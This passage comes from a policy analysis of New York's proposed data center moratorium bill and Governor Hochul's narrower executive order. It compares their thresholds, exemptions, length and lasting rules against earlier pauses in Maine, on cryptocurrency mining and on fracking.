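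The mill's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, then revived the project, submitting new permit applications on 9 November (Valigra, 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). The plans include computing equipment, a new sewer and backup power (McGuire, 2026, *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center*). Governor-elect Hannah Pingree responded that Jay should not be a "testing ground", Valigra (2026) reported the next day in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*.

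If Mills had signed LD 307, the new applications would have had to wait slightly less than a year, and the state would have needed part of that time to review them anyway. In hindsight, the moratorium might have delayed Jay's project, which had already lost its operator once, by several months. Nobody could have known that in April, and a signed moratorium might have discouraged JGT2 from trying again.

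The Jay case is useful for judging how much weight to give a developer's predictions. McDonald expected to start within months, much as Mark Masse expected to start within weeks in Genesee County. But the case is weak evidence of how investors respond to a moratorium, because Maine never had one.

### Cryptocurrency mining, 2022 to 2024

In November 2022 Hochul signed a two-year moratorium on certain New York air permits for cryptocurrency mining. Kelles, who helped write the data center moratorium, sponsored the cryptocurrency bill in the Assembly.

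The law was much narrower than the data center bill. It covered only "proof-of-work" mining, the method Bitcoin uses, in which computers use a great deal of electricity competing to solve a puzzle and earn new coins. The law barred DEC from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied such miners directly, and from renewing a plant's permit if it would supply more electricity for mining. Miners who bought power from the grid, including upstate hydropower, could still open or expand in New York.

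The law also exempted pending applications, so it did not apply to the state's best-known case, Greenidge Generation, which mined bitcoin at a gas plant on Seneca Lake. DEC had separately refused to renew Greenidge's air permit in June 2022 under its ordinary permit process, citing the state's climate law. Greenidge kept operating while it fought the decision, and in November 2025 it settled with DEC for a new permit with lower emissions limits.

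The law ordered DEC to write a generic environmental impact statement on proof-of-work mining. Lawmakers let the moratorium expire in November 2024, before DEC had published a final statement. In October 2025 Krueger and Kelles proposed taxing miners' electricity use instead.

The data center bill's pause could easily end the same way, with permits resuming before anyone has seen the study's results. The same agency would have 18 months to study the whole data center industry, after failing to finish a study of one small part of the computing industry in two years. The bill does set a deadline for the final report and specify its contents, which may help.

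Miners shifted toward other states, but mostly before the law took effect. Foundry, which runs a large pool of bitcoin miners, estimated that New York had about 20 percent of American mining power in October 2021. By June 2022, five months before Hochul signed the bill, its share was around 10 percent. It was just under 9 percent in mid-2023, when Texas had more than a quarter.

Critics could argue that the early decline shows that even talk of a moratorium drives companies away, since lawmakers had been debating one since 2021. But Texas also had cheap electricity and was attracting miners whom China had expelled that year. A falling share also may not mean that miners left New York. The computing power used for mining worldwide more than doubled between October 2021 and mid-2023. If American mining grew at a similar rate, New York could have lost more than half its share and still had about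 as much mining as before.

The cryptocurrency mining moratorium did not deter other large computing projects. New York's queue of large power users grew more than tenfold between 2022 and the end of 2025, which includes both years of the moratorium. The AI boom explains most of that growth, and AI companies had little reason to fear a law about bitcoin. Still, if investors generally avoided states that had recently paused a related industry, the queue should have grown more slowly.

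The halt on cryptocurrency mining is therefore a good guide to how DEC handles a study with a deadline, but a weaker one to whether companies would relocate. It affected few companies, and a miner can truck its machines elsewhere in weeks. The data center bill would stop nearly every large project that has not broken ground.

### Fracking: from a study to a ban

Fracking is the best example for critics who fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. Formally called high-volume hydraulic fracturing, it uses large amounts of water, sand and chemicals to break open rock and release natural gas. Former Gov. Andrew Cuomo's predecessor issued the executive order on fracking, and the process took 12 years. The New York Post story incorrectly credits Cuomo with a quick order that later became law.

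In July 2008 Gov. David Paterson directed DEC to update its 1992 generic environmental impact statement on oil and gas drilling. DEC withheld permits for the new kind of well while it worked on the update, which in practice began a moratorium without a vote by the Legislature.

DEC published a draft in September 2009. The next year the Legislature passed a moratorium that would have expired on 15 May 2011. Paterson vetoed it in December 2010 because it would also have stopped some conventional wells. He instead issued Executive Order No. 41, which required DEC to revise its draft and barred permits for high-volume fracking in horizontal wells until the review was complete. Cuomo took office in January 2011 and kept the order in force.

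DEC then expanded the review, releasing a revised draft in 2011 and asking the state Department of Health in 2012 to examine the risks. In December 2014 health officials recommended that fracking not go ahead until scientists knew more about those risks. DEC published its final impact statement in May 2015 and banned high-volume fracking in its formal findings the following month. The Legislature put the ban into state law in April 2020, and in December 2024 Hochul signed another law extending it to fracking with carbon dioxide.

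Drilling companies could drill in Pennsylvania instead, because the Marcellus Shale, the main gas-bearing rock, continues there. Pennsylvania's gas production rose from about 0.2 trillion cubic feet in 2008 to 4.8 trillion in 2015. New Yorkers kept using gas, much of it from Pennsylvania. Depp predicts something similar for data centers.

The halt also hurt some landowners well before it became permanent. *Valuation of Expectations* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2016) compared property prices on both sides of the Pennsylvania border and estimated that the moratorium reduced the value of the New York properties most likely to see drilling by about 23 percent. Those owners had expected payments from gas companies. Most people who live near a proposed data center can't expect such payments, so a halt might raise the value of their homes.

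Fracking also differs from data centers in that New York's gas is still underground, so companies could drill for it if the state lifted its ban. A pause would do more damage to data center investment, because a data center that a company builds in Ohio instead will stay there.

### When a pause can become permanent

The fracking halt lasted because it had no end date. DEC could extend it by continuing its study, and then make it permanent without a vote in the Legislature. The cryptocurrency moratorium ended on a fixed date even though DEC had not finished its work.

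| Measure | When the pause ends | When the study is due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking review, New York | When DEC completes the study | Before permits can resume | Permanent ban after seven years |
| Cryptocurrency mining law, New York | After two years | Unfinished when the pause ended | Pause lapsed |
| LD 307, Maine | 1 November 2027 | Nine months before the end | Governor vetoed it |
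| Data center bill, New York | After one year | Six months after the end | Awaiting the governor |

In this respect the data center bill is much closer to the cryptocurrency law, since only a new law could extend its pause.

A developer could still worry, because DEC's report must recommend new laws, which could include a permanent limit on the largest data centers. Even without a moratorium, DEC can also refuse an individual permit, as it did with Greenidge.

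Fracking also illustrates the risk of keeping a pause in place until the rules are ready, unless the law sets a final cutoff date.

The 2010 veto is an awkward precedent for critics who would prefer a governor's order to a law. Paterson rejected a moratorium that would have expired in about five months and instead issued a narrower order with no fixed end, and companies never got to drill the wells it put on hold.

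## The governor's narrower pause and the fate of the bill

In May Hochul told reporters, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium", and said she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. On 14 July she signed Executive Order No. 62, the country's first statewide data center moratorium. Her staff told Axios she chose an order because it was the fastest route, and that she would keep working with lawmakers. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) describes the order as a result of talks between the governor and the Legislature after the bill passed.

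Hochul said the scale of the projects had helped change her mind, and that the state had 30 pending applications, Campbell reported. That number is close to the 28 large data centers Gonzalez counted in the grid queue, so Hochul was probably counting requests for power. The order may hold up far fewer DEC applications, because developers often ask for a grid connection long before they apply for environmental permits.

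### What the order stops

Hochul told DEC to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand any data center that uses, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. DEC can still decide applications it declared complete before 14 July, and local governments can still issue their own permits. The definition counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites as one, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), so a developer cannot avoid the pause by dividing a campus.

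Some approvals are "ministerial" rather than discretionary, meaning DEC grants them to anyone who meets fixed conditions. These include registrations and coverage under a general stormwater permit. Davis Polk tells clients that projects needing only ministerial approvals can still go ahead.

This could be a real gap. A row of large diesel generators will often need a discretionary air permit. But a developer who used batteries for backup, bought water from the town and built on a site without wetlands might need no discretionary approval from DEC, and could then build at any size. The bill would close this gap for one year, because it bars DEC from granting a large data center any new approval, discretionary or not.

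The order exempts Empire AI by name, along with facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) incorrectly reports that the bill has the same exemptions. The text published by the New York State Senate excludes only research facilities that a public research institution controls. A private hospital group planning a 60-megawatt data center for its own patients' records could probably build it under the order, but would have to wait under the bill.

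An AI company might even argue that training new models is research. DEC would probably disagree, since the order's examples of research are quantum computing and biomedical work, but the meaning of the word is open to dispute.

DLA Piper correctly points out that the order has no exemption for projects already under construction, so Hochul's pause is stricter than the bill for some developers. If a company broke ground on a 100-megawatt data center this fall with only a general stormwater permit and still needs an air permit, DEC cannot issue that permit under the order but could under the bill. The order is more lenient for a company that had a complete application in June and has not broken ground, because DEC can still give it a permit that the bill would prohibit.

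The pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. The order sets neither a one-year minimum nor a one-year maximum, and Davis Polk warns developers that DEC is holding their applications indefinitely. Accounts of its length differ. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives it as "up to a year", while NYPIRG wrote that the state now had "at least one year" to get its rules right.

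### The order and the bill compared

| | Hochul's order | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the pause | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| DEC approvals on hold | Discretionary permits | All new approvals |
| Length | Until the state finishes its environmental study | One year |
| Exemptions | Applications complete before 14 July; manufacturing, research, education and medical facilities | Projects under construction; renewals and changes to existing approvals; public research facilities |
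| Electricity rates | Regulators must consider ways to protect other customers | Separate rates, fully in force by June 2030 |
| Renewable power | Regulators may ask data centers to pay for clean power | One third from 2030, rising to 90 percent in 2040 |
| Labor | Guidance for local negotiations | Prevailing wages, apprenticeships, US-made iron and steel |
| Host communities | Guidance for local negotiations | Compulsory program, with the amount left to regulators |
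| Who can undo it | Any governor, alone | The Legislature, by passing another law |

Apart from the pause, nearly everything in the order is a study or guidance. State agencies could make some of it binding without a new law, and the Public Service Commission can already create separate rates for large customers. But the commission cannot require prevailing wages on a private building site. If Hochul vetoed the bill, losing its lasting rules would hurt supporters more than losing its pause, since her order already covers nearly all the power that developers have requested.

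The order is also weak because a governor can revoke it with a signature. Paterson's 2010 order on fracking survived only because Cuomo chose to keep it. Hochul won another term in November, so no new governor is likely to take over before January 2031, and the state should have finished its study long before then. The more likely risk is that Hochul loosens the order herself, for instance by exempting one project with strong local support, as Mills wanted to do in Maine. If the moratorium were a law, she would need the Legislature to amend it.

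A law would also be harder to challenge in court than the governor's pause. New York law normally gives DEC 15 days to tell applicants whether their applications are complete. If DEC misses the deadline, it must treat the application as complete. A developer could argue that a governor has no power to suspend a deadline that the Legislature set. DEC would have a decent answer for many projects, because an application generally isn't complete until the project's own environmental review has progressed far enough. The developer's argument would mostly disappear if the Legislature itself ordered the pause.

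### A 30-megawatt data center under each

Suppose a company applies to DEC on 1 February 2027 for permits to build a 30-megawatt data center, and DEC needs eight months to review the application.

Under the order alone, the company gets its permits around the start of October. Neither the pause nor any new rule on renewable power or wages applies to it. The town can ask for money, but the company can refuse, and the town's only leverage is its own zoning and site approval.

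If Hochul had signed the bill on 20 December 2026, DEC could not have issued the permits until 20 December 2027. The bill would have delayed the company by less than three months, as long as it held the required public hearing by mid-September. A developer ready to build on the day she signed would have waited the full year.

The lasting rules would cost this company more than the wait. It would have to get the required shares of its power from renewable sources, pay prevailing wages and separate electricity rates, and pay into a program for the host community.

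The order's higher threshold also makes it easier for some developers to avoid the pause. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider whether they can restructure their projects to fall below 50 megawatts. A company planning a 55-megawatt data center could do that by cutting 6 megawatts, about 11 percent of its capacity, and the town and the grid would get almost the same data center. To avoid the bill's pause, the company would have to cut almost two thirds of the capacity.

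### A million dollars per megawatt

Hochul gave Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, 60 days to write a "Community Investment Framework" that towns could use when they negotiate with developers. The agency's outline, published in July, recommends that a data center operator contribute $1 million per megawatt of expected demand for uses such as water systems, child care, housing and fire stations, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*. The law firm says the amounts are significantly higher than host communities typically get.

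For Stream's 500-megawatt project in Genesee County, the recommendation comes to $500 million. Stream has offered the county, the town and the school district $285 million over 30 years in place of property taxes, so that contribution would nearly triple what it pays them. But $500 million is about 2.6 percent of the $19.4 billion Stream plans to spend. A developer in a hurry could probably afford that, especially if the payments were spread over many years.

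Stream wants about $1.46 billion in tax exemptions for the same project, almost three times the recommended contribution. A local agency could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still give the developer more than the community gets back.

The framework is also not binding, and Hodgson Russ could not tell whether the state would write it into regulations or simply offer it as a resource. If it stays voluntary, a developer can take a 100-megawatt project to a town that asks for $20 million instead of $100 million. The bill would reduce this competition between towns by requiring a host-community program everywhere in the state, but it sets no dollar figure. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone, and if Hochul signed the bill, the commission could adopt the framework's $1 million figure as its starting point.

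Groups that want data centers to pay disagree about what the money should buy. The Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), a letter that 46 other organizations signed, asks the state to make home heat pumps, rooftop solar panels and batteries eligible for funding. Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) argues for measures that help a whole community and offset the harm a data center does, rather than "goodies to buy off individual residents".

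Reinvent Albany's worry is reasonable, because a household that receives a free heat pump may stop raising concerns about noise. But if a data center raises electricity prices, better insulation and more efficient heating can reduce the harm, because the household buys fewer kilowatt-hours at the higher price. The bill's host-community program would pay for these upgrades, as the coalition wants.

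The 60 days ended on 12 September, although Reinvent Albany gives November as the due date. Campbell was still reporting the $1 million figure in late October, so the public comments do not seem to have changed it.

### Grid costs and the September reporting rules

Hochul also told the Department of Public Service to form a working group on connecting data centers and other large users to the grid. The group had to start within 60 days and report to the commission within 90 days, by 12 October. One of its tasks is to decide how "beneficiary pays" should apply to network upgrades and to "resource adequacy", the cost of having enough power plants to meet peak demand.

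New York's existing rule mostly leaves out resource adequacy. If the working group found a way to charge data centers for the capacity they need, that would close much of the gap, though data centers could still raise the wholesale price of the electricity itself.

The department must also consider, but does not have to create, a "New York Grid Acceleration Fund". Data centers might have to pay upfront for grid improvements, cut their use when the grid is short of power, and contribute to an insurance pool in case a project fails after a utility has built for it. They might also have to pay for new clean power plants or batteries for their own use. The proposal is in some ways more ambitious than the bill, which makes financial guarantees optional and does not require data centers to reduce their demand in an emergency.

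These ideas feed into the proceeding the commission opened in February. According to Mondaq, the commission planned to hold a technical conference in that proceeding before the end of December, with staff proposals to follow the next February. Separately, DEC must report by July 2027 on whether data centers need new rules for taking water from rivers, lakes and wells.

In September Hochul announced another set of requirements. Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, describes them as transparency, safety and incident reporting rules for data center developers and operators. They probably fall under the RAISE Act, a state law about the developers of the most powerful AI models. If so, they concern accidents and dangers involving AI models and would not help a town worried about its water or its electricity bills.

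### How soon the study could end the pause

Hochul expects her pause to last about a year, but that would require a fast study. Comments on the draft scope closed on 4 November. The department still has to settle the scope, write a draft statement, take comments, hold a hearing, revise the draft and issue findings.

New York's usual rules give the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft and require an agency to wait at least ten days after the final statement before it issues findings. To finish by 14 July 2027, the department would need to publish the final statement by 4 July. If comments, the hearing and revisions take two months, the draft would have to come out in early May. That leaves the department six months to write it after the earlier comment period closes.

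DEC took 14 months to produce its first draft on fracking, even though it was updating an existing study of oil and gas drilling. It has no earlier study of data centers to update. Officials could finish in July 2027 if they keep the study narrow, but the groups that commented this fall want it broader. If Hochul grants their requests, the pause will probably last longer than she has told voters to expect.

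If Hochul signed the bill in late December and the study lasted into 2028, the bill's pause would end before the order's. DEC could then approve data centers of 20 to 50 megawatts, while the largest ones would remain paused under the order.

### Support from the industry and criticism from both sides

Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, told Campbell that Hochul had taken "a pretty moderate position". The trade group, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill. The order is also a halt on data centers, but it became a useful argument for a veto once the Legislature had passed something stricter. Many of the group's other members rent computing power and will never build a 50-megawatt site.

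Bruce Blakeman, the Republican county executive who ran against Hochul, opposed any pause. He accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses" and of "saying no to the fastest-growing industry in the world". In a debate he asked why she needed time to work out a policy after four years in office.

The question is fair, but the timing of the requests makes it less damaging. New York had only six large projects in its grid queue in 2022, and most of the current requests arrived in 2025, so Hochul could hardly have written rules for today's proposals in her first year. But she had all of 2025 to notice the surge, and the commission did not open its proceeding until February 2026.

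City Journal's "beneficiary pays" argument against the bill would apply equally to the governor's order, though it is a stronger argument against a halt than against new rates.

Supporters of the bill welcomed the order but still wanted Hochul to sign the bill. NYPIRG credited her with "getting the ball rolling" and said that signing the bill would add protections. *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reports that the Senate sponsor was pressing her again in late August, and that the 20-megawatt threshold was one of the main differences between the bill and the order. Around the same time, about 200 people gathered at a natural area in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, to ask her to sign, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026).

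Some of NYPIRG's demands go well beyond the bill. The group wants data centers to use "not one electron" from the existing grid. Taken literally, that would require every data center to disconnect from the grid or supply its own new power plants. The bill would require neither, although Campbell mistakenly reports that it would make data centers produce their own energy.

On this point Hochul's own promise is tougher than the bill. She said during the campaign that, whatever she decided about the bill, data centers would have to "bring their own power" or pay a premium for electricity. How tough that is depends on the size of the premium. If it were small, data centers could keep using the grid as before for a fee. Setting a premium large enough to cover their effect on other customers' electricity bills would require an estimate like Bowring's for PJM.

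### The polls and the governor's race

When Hochul signed the order, she said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). She then included the pause in her campaign advertisements. The polls suggest that this was politically safe, but they provide much less evidence about the bill.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
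|---|---|---|
| Siena, August 2026 | Hochul's moratorium | Voters supported it two to one |
| Siena, released 23 September | A data center near the voter's area after the moratorium ends | 63 percent would not want one |
| Quinnipiac, released 21 October | The most important issue in choosing a governor | 2 percent of likely voters named AI data centers |

None of these questions, as Campbell describes them, had voters choose between a 20-megawatt and a 50-megawatt threshold, or between an order and a law. A voter who supported Hochul's moratorium in August may have wanted something stronger or may have thought the order was enough, so Gonzalez and Tech:NYC could both cite the two-to-one result.

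The September answer also doesn't necessarily show that voters oppose data centers statewide. Someone can refuse one nearby and still want more of them elsewhere in the state, as with landfills and prisons. But if 63 percent of voters oppose a data center in their own area, developers will have trouble finding willing towns even after the state's pause ends.

Voters may still have cared about data centers despite the Quinnipiac result, because people could name only one issue, and 22 percent chose the economy while 19 percent chose the cost of living, which includes electricity bills. But the result does make it hard to credit the moratorium with Hochul's victory. She already led Blakeman 50 to 41 in Siena's September poll of likely voters. She "soundly defeated" him in November, according to *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026), published by the Albany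 news site City & State.

### Where the bill stands

Law firms began predicting a veto as soon as Hochul signed her order. Hodgson Russ thought a veto was likely by the end of the year, because she had issued the order instead of acting on the bill. But she could not have acted on the bill in July, because the Legislature had not sent it to her. It had not been sent by 10 June, according to Mintz (2026). Hochul had taken no public position on the bill by late October, and it still had not reached her when Dalban covered a rally on 2 December.

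The delay is weak evidence of what Hochul will do. Governors often leave disputed bills until late in the year, and on 23 November she acted on 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21, according to Clark (2026), in *Full list*. One of the vetoed bills would have increased scrutiny of utility companies. A veto rate of about a third is high enough to worry the data center bill's supporters, but most of the 61 bills had nothing to do with energy, and none had been central to a governor's campaign.

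Hochul has good reasons to veto the bill. The building trades and the technology industry dislike it, and she can point to her own pause, which is already in force. The Lexington Institute adds that she comes from Buffalo and has often spoken about upstate New York's need for jobs. One reason to sign it is that she has promised data centers will pay for their power and give communities millions of dollars, but her order does not require developers to do either.

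The governor seems least likely to sign the bill as it stands. A veto would be simpler, but signing it with chapter amendments would let her keep the parts that match her promises. For example, she could ask lawmakers to raise the threshold for the pause to 50 megawatts but keep it at 20 for the separate rates and the host-community program. The sponsors would have reason to accept, because the pause would still cover most of the power demand that worries them and they would get permanent rules in return.

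Under such a deal, DEC would have to refuse permits to a 30-megawatt data center until lawmakers returned in January and passed the amendments, even though both sides had already agreed to allow the project.

If legislative leaders deliver the bill on 19 December and the ten-day limit applies, Hochul will have until 31 December to decide.
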